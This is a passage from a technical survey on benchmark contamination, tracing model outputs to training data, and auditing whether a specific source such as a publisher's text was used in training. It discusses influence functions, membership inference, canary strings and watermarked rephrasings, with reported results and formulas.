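Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how much models depend on familiar code. They changed the appearance of each SWE-bench Verified task but kept the bug and the required behaviour the same. The table shows the share of tasks solved after they reworded the issue, after they replaced the project's own file and code names, and after they made all their changes together, which also included reordering and rewriting some of the code.

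| Version of the task | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Issue reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Names replaced | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| All changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

Rewording the issue made little difference, so the models' success does not seem to depend on memorizing its exact wording. Replacing the names lowered all three scores. In one Django task, a model needed 217 actions instead of 37 to navigate the renamed code, although it eventually submitted the same fix.

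The drop could mean that the models knew the repository well or had memorized particular fixes, since new names would interfere with both. The new names may also make the code harder to understand, for example if Django's `QuerySet`, which represents a database query, became `LedgerSuite`.

To check whether the changes simply made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27 percent) both with and without the changes. This suggests the changes do not make unfamiliar tasks much harder, but the sample is small. If the model had lost the same proportion of its successes as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer tasks.

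### Paraphrased and equivalent questions

A model can also train on a reworded version of a test question. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact test questions leaves paraphrases, partial solutions and discussions in the training data. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which describes a search tool that also matches similar words, lists 36 benchmark items that the tool flagged and an exact search did not. Several were classified in manual checks as semantic contamination, meaning the training text had the same content in different words.

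Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such semantic duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3. They count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. They searched 1 percent of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data for the closest matches to each test problem, then had another language model judge whether the matches were duplicates.

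Every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9 percent of the competition problems in CodeForces. GPT-3's 13-word rule would have removed only 0.10 percent of the MBPP duplicates and 6.09 percent of the CodeForces ones. An overlap search can therefore miss almost all the problems equivalent to those in a programming test, even though it can flag nearly every item in a reading test whose answers never leaked.

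Whether these duplicates count as contamination is debatable. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a common programming exercise. A duplicate of it in a large corpus may show only that the test covers common tasks, and training on such exercises is a normal way to learn programming.

Spiesberger and colleagues tried to distinguish useful learning from test preparation. They trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half a benchmark's questions, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark.

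| Further training | Questions with duplicates in training | Other questions | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | 66.0% overall | 66.0% overall | 28.3% |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: newly written equivalents | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MBPP: none | 46.4% overall | 46.4% overall | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: equivalents in Python | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

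On MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, scores rose by about 20 points on both halves but did not improve on the related benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization. The evidence is limited because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark throughout. On MBPP, equivalent problems also improved the score on another programming test, which looks more like a gain in programming ability. On ZebraLogic, equivalent puzzles barely helped and sometimes lowered the score.

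The researchers also tested an amount of duplication meant to be realistic, with four equivalents of each selected MuSR question among 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the remaining MuSR questions than the same models trained without the equivalents. However, the estimate of four in 10,000 came from MBPP, and the researchers had found no natural duplicates of MuSR questions. They also added equivalents of 125 questions at once, so 5 percent of the training examples were equivalents of MuSR questions. The experiment shows that equivalent questions can raise a score considerably, but not that they have raised MuSR scores in practice.

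## Tracing an output to the data behind it

A user can try to trace a model's sentence to its training data by searching the corpus for documents that contain the same words, or by estimating how the output's probability would change if a document had not been in the training data. Both methods run into difficulty when the corpus contains many copies of the wording. A search finds more matching documents than anyone can read, and the estimated effect of removing any one of them is close to zero.

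### Searching for matching text

OLMoTrace, the search tool Liu and colleagues built for the OLMo models, covers 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens and traces an answer in about 4.5 seconds.

1. It finds the runs of words in the answer that occur word for word in the training data, and ignores any run that is part of a longer match.
2. For each run, it multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens, and it keeps only the runs with the lowest products. For an answer of 450 tokens, it keeps 23.
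3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining run. If more than ten contain the run, it picks ten at random.
4. It ranks the retrieved documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives more weight to rare words.

The second step favours long runs and unusual words. If three tokens each make up a thousandth of the corpus, the product of their frequencies is 10⁻⁹. For ten such tokens, it is 10⁻³⁰. Like the word counts that some membership tests use, this product doesn't measure how often the whole run occurs, so a licence clause with unusual words looks rare even if it is in thousands of documents. An early version of OLMoTrace dropped runs with more than ten occurrences. Liu and colleagues abandoned that rule because many documents have more than ten copies, so the results would have been incomplete.

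If a run of text occurs in 1,000 documents and the tool retrieves ten of them at random, each document has a 1 percent chance of being retrieved. A publisher that sees its page in the results knows that the page is in the corpus, but the tool showed it rather than one of the 990 omitted documents by chance. A publisher whose page is missing from the results cannot tell whether the page is in the corpus.

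Exact search also fails when a model changes a few words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks the match into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind a competing method on those longer than 15.

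### Confident output without a match

Wuhrmann and colleagues measured how often a search can trace low-perplexity output to training data. They had the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model continue short quotations from Wikipedia articles on four technical subjects, then searched the Pile for every six-token window of very confident output.

| Subject | Windows | No match | 1 to 4 matches | 5 to 49 matches | 50 or more |
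|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1,336 | 62% | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| Drugs | 988 | 33% | 7.5% | 9.3% | 50% |
| Genetics | 1,337 | 64% | 7.7% | 11% | 17% |
| Nuclear physics | 1,040 | 75% | 8.1% | 9.3% | 8% |

Only 41 percent of the 4,701 windows had an exact match. About 20 percent had between 1 and 49 matches, few enough for a person to read. Half of the windows about drugs had 50 or more. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute this to long, repeated drug names and to the many biomedical papers in the Pile.

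Some of the unmatched windows may have a source in the corpus, because the search index splits text into tokens differently from Pythia and can miss strings that are there. About a fifth of all windows partly repeated the prompt, and a model can predict such repetition without having memorized anything. The windows also overlap, so a single stretch of nine high-probability tokens counts four times. Even so, a model can evidently assign high probability to wording that nobody wrote. The share of matched windows hardly depended on model size. On genetics, it stayed between 28 and 36 percent for models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

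### Influence functions

A search cannot determine whether a matching document affected the model, and retraining without each document in turn is far too expensive. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an approximation from statistics that needs only the finished model. The influence of a training document *z* on another text *z′* is

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = -\nabla_\theta L(z', \hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

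- $\hat\theta$ is the list of the model's parameters after training, which in theory minimize the average loss over all *n* training documents.
- $L(z, \hat\theta)$ is the model's loss on *z*.
- $\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$ is the gradient of that loss. It has one number for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases.
- $\top$ turns the first gradient on its side, so that the whole product is a single number.
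- $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how strongly the training data as a whole resist a change to the parameters, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse.

The formula can be derived by increasing the weight of *z* in training by a small amount ε, which shifts the best parameters by about $-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on *z′* gives the change in that loss. Removing *z* is the same as lowering its weight by 1/*n*, so the predicted change in loss is $-\mathcal{I}/n$. If this is positive, the loss rises without *z*, which means *z* was helping the model predict *z′*.

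Koh and Liang checked the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and its predictions closely matched the results of actual retraining. Language models violate the formula's assumptions, because developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum and the Hessian may have no usable inverse. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters by approximating the Hessian. They warn that influence functions poorly match the effects of real retraining and describe only small adjustments around the trained model. They found influence spread over many training sequences, although they could search only a fraction of the corpus.

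The formula gives low scores to text that the model predicts well. At the output layer, the gradient for a token is proportional to one minus its probability. This factor is 0.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1, but 0.01 for a memorized token with a probability of 0.99. When a model reproduces a famous passage, the factor is small for both the output and every training copy of it, so the product of the two gradients is even smaller.

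### Counterfactual influence

Zhang and colleagues avoided the approximation by using the 400 models that they had trained to measure counterfactual memorization. They define the counterfactual influence of a training document *x* on another text *x′* as

$$\text{infl}(x \Rightarrow x') = \mathbb{E}_{S \subset D,\; x \in S}\big[M(A(S), x')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \subset D,\; x \notin S}\big[M(A(S), x')\big]$$

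The symbols mean the same as in the definition of counterfactual memorization, which is the special case where *x′* is *x*. The score is how much more accurately models predict *x′* when *x* was in their training data than when it was not.

For a typical news article outside the training set, every training document had an influence close to zero. The training documents with more influence were mostly near-copies of the held-out article. One raised accuracy on a held-out article by 37.8 percentage points, and the two differed only in whether the web address began with "http" or "https". An Associated Press story about Pope Benedict XVI had an influence of 12.1 points on the same story from another site. For two differently worded reports of one hockey game, the influence was 6.7 points.

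Templated texts had low influence scores even when the two documents were very similar. Zhang and colleagues explain that many similar training documents "split the influence", just as near-duplicates lower one another's counterfactual memorization.

### How copies divide the credit

In the counting model from earlier, removing all 1,000 copies of a text raises the loss by 4.6 nats, but the effects of removing each copy separately sum to only about 0.01. Influence functions also give a total of about 0.01, because they measure the effect of a tiny change in one copy's weight while the other 999 stay in place.

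The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in game theory in 1953, is another way to divide the total. Computing it means adding the copies one at a time, crediting each with the improvement it brings, and averaging that credit over all possible orders. In any order, the first copy adds 2.30 nats, the second adds 0.56, and the last adds 0.00001. Because the copies are identical, each gets the same average credit of 4.6/1,000, or 0.0046 nats, which is about 470 times the effect of removing one copy.

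Both numbers are correct. The removal effect predicts how a model trained on 999 copies would behave, while the Shapley value divides credit for the combined effect of all the copies. That division also depends on which sources share the credit. Suppose that the archive in the earlier case holds 900 of the copies and a single site holds the other 100.

| Measure, in nats | Archive with 900 copies | Site with 100 copies |
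|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing all its copies | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| Credit if every copy gets an equal share | 4.14 | 0.46 |
| Shapley credit if the two owners are the players | 2.34 | 2.26 |

If each copy gets an equal share of the credit, the archive gets 90 percent. Treating the owners as the players instead gives it 51 percent, because either owner's copies alone would have taught the model the passage almost as well. Paying owners by the copy would also reward them for posting duplicates.

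A document can therefore have an influence score near zero even when its wording determined the output. In the example, the model predicts the continuation only because the training data contained it, yet an auditor would dismiss the scores of all 1,000 documents that contain it as noise.

### Documents that rank highly for everything

Influence scores can also be too high. A document's gradient sums contributions from all its tokens, so long documents tend to have large gradients. A large gradient can give a document a high score for many unrelated outputs.

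Suppose a model had only two parameters and the gradient for an output was (1, 0). A short, relevant document has the gradient (0.9, 0.1), and a long, irrelevant one has (5, 50). The dot product with the output's gradient is 0.9 for the relevant document and 5 for the irrelevant one. Dividing each dot product by the lengths of the two gradients gives 0.99 and 0.10, which puts the relevant document first.

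This division, called unit normalization, is one of the corrections in TrackStar, a method from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Its score for a training document *z* and an output *q* is

$$\frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}, \qquad G(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

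*V* contains the typical squared size of each parameter's gradient. Dividing by its square root stops a few extreme parameters from dominating. *P* uses random projection to compress the billions of entries to 65,536. *R* approximates the Hessian in this compressed space. Chang and colleagues calculate *R* partly from the test questions, which reduces the weight of anything the questions have in common. Without that step, many of the top documents merely resembled the questions' template.

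TrackStar searched all 365 million passages of C4 to trace the outputs of a model with 8 billion parameters. It still returned some irrelevant pages. When the model wrongly answered "English" to a question about the language of the word "Présent", one of the top passages repeated many times a notice that an entry "is only available in English".

A normalized score can identify the copies of a recited passage, but it no longer estimates the effect of removing one of them from the corpus. If the output is an exact copy of a training document and the method scores both texts whole, their gradients are identical and the score is 1, the maximum, whether the corpus contains one copy of the document or 1,000.

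### Stating a fact and teaching it

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25 on 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located. They checked whether each method's top passages stated the fact and whether those passages affected the model. To measure the effect, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

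| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko, a search by similarity of meaning | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| Gradients without normalization | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| Gradients with normalization | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability 2.5 times as much. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences known to state each fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar selected.

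The second measure favours TrackStar by design, since a training step moves the model along a passage's gradient and TrackStar picks passages whose gradients match the question's. The measure also tests what a passage would teach the model now, which may differ from what the passage taught it during the original training. If a model has already trained on a thousand statements of a fact, one more will change little. Chang and colleagues found fewer fact-stating passages among the top results for facts with at least 10,000 occurrences than for facts of moderate frequency. They suggest that the model learned very common facts early, so that their gradients had shrunk by the end of training. Some faulty questions about these very common facts also contributed.

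Another reason for the mismatch is that models often answer from partial information. The model correctly completed the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a professor called Alemayehu Mariam. A model can learn that the first name is Ethiopian and guess the capital. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage said only that he was born in Amsterdam.

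Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this by retraining. They trained a model from scratch on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and looked at 3,221 facts whose two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, occurred together at least ten times. The model had learned about 660 of these facts. The researchers then deleted every sentence they could find that contained both names, along with sentences containing only one of them if that name was fairly rare, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model failed on only 261 of the facts the first had learned. Some mentions may have escaped the filter, but the second model could evidently still get many facts right without the sentences that state them.

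For those 261 facts, Sindlinger and colleagues had good reason to think the deleted sentences mattered, so they checked whether influence functions would find them. When they used an approximation called K-FAC, 66 percent of the ten most influential sentences contained only one of the two names, and 19 percent contained both. Normalization caused a new error here, because it gives great weight to a single name in a very short text. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22 percent of the top results. TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC on facts, but with every method, sentences containing both names filled at most 26 percent of the top ten places.

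### Code and mathematics pages

When most of the top documents come from one source, the reason may simply be that the source supplies much of the corpus. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) corrected for this by dividing each source's share of the top documents by its share of the training data. A source that supplies 2 percent of the data and 10 percent of the top documents would have a ratio of 5. They scored 5 million documents, sampled to have roughly the same mix of sources as the training data, for two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones.

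Among the 50 most influential documents for the mathematical questions, StackExchange had a ratio of 50 for the smaller model and 62 for the larger. A collection of mathematics and trivia had ratios of 24 and 21, respectively. Other code had a ratio of about 2 further down the rankings. For the factual questions, the mathematics and trivia collection had ratios of 27 and 16, and Wikipedia had ratios of 5 and 6.

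These ratios are not enough to conclude that code teaches models to do arithmetic. The same sources were also overrepresented at the bottom of the rankings, among documents that made the answers less probable. Code and StackExchange also stood out for control questions that looked mathematical but required no reasoning, such as asking for the slope of a line just after stating it. Pages from these sources may strongly affect any output with numbers and symbols. Ruis and colleagues divided the scores by the size of each document's gradient, so large gradients alone cannot explain the pattern.

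Comparing questions gives better evidence. Documents that influenced the answer to one question about slopes tended to influence the answers to others, with an average correlation of 0.32 in the smaller model. The correlation with the control question about a slope was only 0.05. Many of the top documents showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in a formula. But for linear equations, Ruis and colleagues concluded that superficial similarities could explain most of the correlation.

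Comparing a source's credit with its share of the data corrects for how many documents the source has, but not for copies of its text in other sources. If Wikipedia's sentences recur on hundreds of other sites, each Wikipedia page gets less credit than an equally useful page that nobody copied. Wikipedia's ratio of 5 or 6 could then understate how much the models learned from its wording.

### Scoring groups of documents

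An obvious remedy is to score all the copies together. The usual way to estimate a group's influence is to add up the scores of its members, which fails for duplicates as the counting model showed. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction. For a group *S* in a training set of *N* documents, they estimate the change in a loss *f* after removing the whole group as

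$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla_\theta f^{\top} u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\, u_S^{\top} H_f\, u_S, \qquad u_S = \sum_{z \in S} H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The first term is the usual sum. The second, where $H_f$ is the Hessian of *f*, compares every pair of documents in the group. It is large when the documents push the parameters in the same direction, as near-duplicates do.

Heo and colleagues tested the formula on image classifiers and regression models small enough to retrain without each group of examples. They deliberately chose groups of similar examples. The correction improved the rank correlation with the true effects in all six settings, by up to 0.67. For a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, they used the formula only to choose examples for further training. The average test score was 57.3 with examples chosen by the plain sum, 63.0 with randomly chosen examples, and 66.9 with examples chosen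 by the corrected formula. The plain sum had probably selected many redundant examples.

The correction would not solve the problem in the case of 1,000 copies. The table shows the correction applied to the counting model, with the log-odds of the continuation as the only parameter.

| Copies removed, out of 1,000 | True cost in nats | Sum of single influences | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
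| 100 | 0.00109 | 0.00098 | 0.00103 |
| 500 | 0.00975 | 0.00490 | 0.00611 |
| 1,000 | 4.60 | 0.0098 | 0.0147 |

The correction closes about half the gap when 100 copies are missing, but the estimate is still about 300 times too small when every copy is missing. Both versions of the estimate extrapolate from a model that has memorized the passage almost perfectly, and almost all of the loss comes from removing the last few copies.

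In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust the model to make a generated text more probable, and separately to make it less probable, and measure how the loss on the training data changes. The method can score pieces of data of any size, from short passages upwards. But identical copies have identical losses in any one model, so they receive the same score, and the method does not reveal which of them the model needed.

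The methods measure different things, so the choice of method can decide a dispute. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim and omit negative results from others. For one of 1,000 identical copies of a recited text, a publisher could cite a normalized score of 1 and the developer a removal effect of 0.00001 nats, both correctly.

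## Audits that can isolate one source

A publisher who suspects that a company trained a model on its edition of a novel has to show that the model would behave differently without that edition. A membership score does not show this, because it compares the edition with other texts. Some audits can, but most of them require the publisher to act before publication, and the rest require the developer's help or a passage that occurs in no other copy.

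### Why a membership score is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that an accuser in court would have to establish the test's false-positive rate, which is the chance that it would flag this edition if the company had trained the same model without it. Measuring that rate means training many such models without the edition. Outsiders know neither the full training data nor the procedure, and they could rarely afford the computing power.

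Testers usually measure how often the test flags other texts that the existing model has not trained on. This is different from how often the test would flag the text in question across models that had not trained on it. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that half of all models predict well without having trained on it, while every model predicts other new texts badly. A tester who tried the other texts would report a false-positive rate of zero, when the true rate for this text is 50 percent. The true rate would be close to 100 percent for an edition of *Pride and Prejudice*, which almost any model trained on the web predicts well.

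Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that these tests often flagged examples that merely resembled a training example. The tests could identify a group of similar examples that the model had memorized, but not which of them was in the training data. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about copyright audits, where the scores mostly reflect wording and differences between the groups of texts.

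Comparing texts from just before and just after a model's cutoff date helps only a little, because it works only for recent publications and the stated date may be wrong. A company may also have collected a site years before the cutoff, in which case none of the site's recent texts were in the training data.

### Pooling weak signals

In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) agree that tests on single texts are close to guessing, but argue that an author with many texts can still find out whether a model was trained on them. Their method, dataset inference, needs both published texts and unpublished ones of the same kind, such as rejected drafts.

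1. The tester splits both the published and the unpublished texts into two halves.
2. On the first halves, the tester computes 52 membership scores for every text and fits a linear model that learns which scores separate published from unpublished.
3. The tester applies the linear model to the second halves and uses a t-test to check whether the published texts look more like training data.

Maini and colleagues tested this on Pythia models, using the Pile's training and held-out texts as the two groups. With 1,000 texts, the method detected training on all 20 parts of the Pile, and for more than half of the parts it needed only about 100. It produced no false positives when both groups were held-out texts. The threshold was a p-value of 0.1, which would lead to false accusations against one innocent developer in ten, though many of the actual p-values were far lower.

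Zhang and colleagues object to the use of drafts. A finished article is more polished than its drafts, so a model may predict it better without having trained on it. Once a work is published, other web pages also repeat its details. Suppose J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter", and a developer removed every excerpt of the books from the training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to the published version than to the other, because it had trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. Dataset inference is therefore least reliable for works that other people quote and discuss, which are the works with the most copies.

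*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) independently tested three methods on 25 models and found that only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. The table shows the results for four parts of the Pile, with 2,000 texts in each set and four sizes of Pythia.

| Method | Comparison | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | held-out texts of the same kind | 28 of 32 |
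| Post-hoc dataset inference | texts that a model writes to resemble the originals | 12 of 32 |
| CoDeC | the same text with and without another text from its dataset in the prompt | 16 of 32 |

CoDeC counts how often added examples make a model less confident, on the theory that examples help less with familiar material. It flagged every set, including those the model had not trained on. Dataset inference did well here because the Pile's held-out texts are a fair comparison, but it produced false positives when Zarzecki and colleagues compared the training and test portions of benchmarks, which can differ in style.

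Banaei and colleagues show how much a fair comparison improves an audit. Their test could rarely identify a single document, but with access to the exact twin model, 13 of their coin-flip pairs gave it an 80 percent chance of detecting training at the 5 percent significance level. The test needed 14 pairs with a model retrained on the same data in another order, and 87 with the earlier published version of the model. After the training that turns a base model into a chatbot, 89 percent of the average effect remained.

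### Random strings and the rank test

Before publishing a text, an author can also plant a canary in it, which is a string drawn at random from a large set. The canary can go, for example, in a part of a web page that readers do not see. The author keeps the other strings in the set private.

To test a model, the author uses it to score the published and unpublished strings, then finds the published string's rank. If the model never trained on the published string, its scores don't depend on which string the author drew. Every string is then equally likely to be the published one, so the chance that the published string ranks among the top *k* of *N* strings is at most *k*/*N*. Zhang and colleagues point out that this holds for any model, however it was trained, so the test requires no retraining.

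Suppose the author draws 1,000 strings in the same way, publishes one and keeps 999. If the published string scores above all 999, the p-value is 1/1,000, or 0.001, as in the order test for benchmarks, except that here the author has made sure the choice was random. To convince a court, the author would also need to prove that the list existed before publication, perhaps by depositing it with a notary. The number of tests also matters, because 100 separate tests at the 0.001 level have an almost 10 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

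The rank test avoids the problem of common text because it scores only the canary, not the text around it. If a newspaper adds a canary to its copy of a famous speech, the thousands of other copies make the speech easy to predict but give the model no information about the canary.

A positive result shows that the model trained on material descended from the newspaper's copy. The developer may have collected it from another site that copied the page, canary included. A publisher could narrow down the source by putting different strings in its free pages, its paywalled pages and the files it sends to licensees. In the dispute over O'Reilly's paywalled books, such strings could have distinguished the publisher's previews from its full text, but distinguishing the publisher's website from a pirated copy of the same file would have required a different string in every customer's file.

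### How many repetitions the strings need

A rank test can fail to detect training if the model has not learned the string well enough. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, studied this with hashes, which are random-looking strings computed from files. Some hashes recur in programmers' questions on StackExchange, which is part of the training data of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM. Wei and colleagues compared BLOOM's loss on these hashes with its loss on random strings of the same form.

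Detection became reliable, with a false-positive rate below 5 percent, once a hash had occurred about 90 times. Longer hashes were much easier to detect. Some 128-character hashes stood out by ten standard deviations after only 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes produced strong signals only above 100. Repetition within one document helped less than repetition across documents. In separate experiments with small models, adding the string to more than about 200 documents improved detection only slightly.

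Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, adapted the old mapmakers' trick of drawing nonexistent streets to catch copyists. They inserted artificial sentences into public-domain books, and a partner team trained CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on 3 trillion tokens that included the books. Traps of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times in a book reached an AUC of 0.748 with the best score. The AUC fell to 0.639 with 100 copies and 0.552 with 10. Training covered the books twice, so each trap appeared in training twice as many times as these counts.

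An AUC of 0.748 is far from proof, because about a quarter of unpublished strings would score above a typical trap, which corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.25. Pooling about 11 such traps from separate books would give an even chance of a p-value below 0.001, if the scores are normally distributed.

Deduplication is the main threat to repeated strings. Methods that compare whole documents miss these strings, as they miss shared quotations, but methods that delete repeated passages of 50 tokens or more would remove the 100-token traps. Olmo 3 removes only repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, so a 128-character hash would remain if the text around it differs from page to page.

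In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) avoided deduplication by making every copy slightly different. They trained CroissantLLM further on books containing ten copies of each 100-token trap. Exact copies gave an AUC of 0.90, and replacing four tokens in each copy lowered it to 0.87. With 32 tokens replaced, the AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. Four evenly spaced replacements were enough to avoid deletion at the 50-token limit. The experiment used a short final round of training on a small set of books, so ten copies would probably not be enough in pretraining.

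Rewriting is harder to guard against. A developer who has another model rephrase web pages before training, as Olmo 3's developers did with some of theirs, would remove most random strings but keep the content. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* argues that evidence for a court must hold up even if a developer does this on purpose.

### Watermarked rephrasings

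Hidden strings are awkward in an exam or a printed book. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) spreads the random signal through the wording instead. A language model rephrases each text several times, keeping the meaning but using a different secret key for each version. At every position, the key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and the model favours green words, so each key leaves its own pattern of word choices. The author publishes one version, picked at random, and keeps the rest private.

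The tester then compares the model's perplexity on the public version of text *i* with its average perplexity on the *m* private versions:

$$d_i = \text{PPL}(x_i^{\text{public}}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{PPL}(x_{i,j}^{\text{private}})$$

A model that has not trained on the public versions should show no consistent preference for them, so the differences should average about zero. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether the average is below zero. Suppose the average difference is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 2. With 100 texts, *t* is −1 and *p* is about 0.16. With 600 texts, *t* is −2.45 and *p* is about 0.007.

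Rastogi and colleagues inserted rephrased questions from four exams, each appearing once, into 6.7 billion tokens of web text and continued training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the mixture. Their test detected all four exams, with p-values between 0.0007 and 0.000007, whereas ordinary membership scores were no better than guessing. About 600 questions were enough for consistent detection, and using more than five private versions added little. The test did not flag other questions from the same exams that carried the same public key, so the model was responding to the particular questions rather than the watermark's style.

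Both versions must come from the same process. In most of the exams, a bag-of-words classifier could easily tell human-written questions from machine rephrasings, so comparing an original with its rephrasing would repeat the error of using unsuitable non-members. The rephrased exams remained usable. Llama 3 8B scored 68.9 on the original TriviaQA quiz and 66.3 on the rephrased one, but only 44.3 on a version with a signal hidden by swapping letters for lookalikes from other alphabets. Authors may be less satisfied with rephrasings of their own work, since researchers who reviewed rephrasings of 40 of their abstracts wanted changes to 12.

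| Method | Model and training | Repetitions | Result | Effect of deleting repeated passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings (hashes) | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters, pretraining | about 90, or 12 for some long hashes | reliable at the 5% level | depends on the minimum length |
| Copyright traps | CroissantLLM, 1.3 billion, pretraining | 1,000 per book, seen twice | AUC 0.748 | removes them at a 50-token minimum |
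| Altered traps | CroissantLLM, further training | 10 per book | AUC 0.87 | survive |
| Watermarked rephrasings | Pythia, 1 billion, further training | 1 of each text, about 600 texts | *p* about 0.001 | survive, since nothing repeats |

The results are not directly comparable, because models retain text seen recently in training better and the last two methods have only been tested in further training. All four methods need the model's token probabilities, but *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes a watermark that a tester can detect from generated text alone, even when marked text is less than 5 percent of the tokens in further training.

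Rastogi and colleagues argue that their test escapes the Harry Potter objection because the public and private versions have the same meaning and publication would make both more familiar. This holds for the content but not for the wording, because people who quote the text will quote the public version. If a rephrased article became famous, a model could learn its word choices from the quotations without training on the article itself.

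### Retraining without the source

A developer can measure a source's contribution directly by retraining a model several times with the source and several times without it. In the runs without it, the developer should replace the source with other text, as Banaei and colleagues did, so that all the models train on the same number of tokens.

Which copies an audit should remove depends on the claim it tests. To test whether a model recites a speech because it trained on the wording, the audit has to remove every copy, including near-copies. The experiment with deleted web text showed that a model can still complete many passages when only the exact copies are deleted. If the claim is that one newspaper's archive made a difference, the audit should remove only the archive's copies, because the others would have been in the training data anyway.

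Confusing the two claims leads to large errors. In the earlier example of an archive with 900 of the 1,000 copies, a newspaper that removed every copy and attributed the whole effect to its archive would overstate the archive's contribution by a factor of more than fifty. Testing a broader claim, about what the model would be like if nobody had ever published the speech, would require removing the commentary too.

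This takes too much computation for most disputes. Training CroissantLLM took 17 days on 240 A100 processors, or about 98,000 processor-hours. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 270 times as much, or 26 million processor-hours.

Repeating only the last stage of training, as Banaei and colleagues did, takes far less compute than repeating all of it, since that stage had little more than 1 percent as many tokens as pretraining. But this measures only what a source adds in that stage, and the model may have learned the text earlier. Training small models from scratch is another substitute, but small models memorize less. Approximations that score a group of documents without retraining take even less compute, but they fail when the group contains every copy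 of a text.

### Texts published long ago

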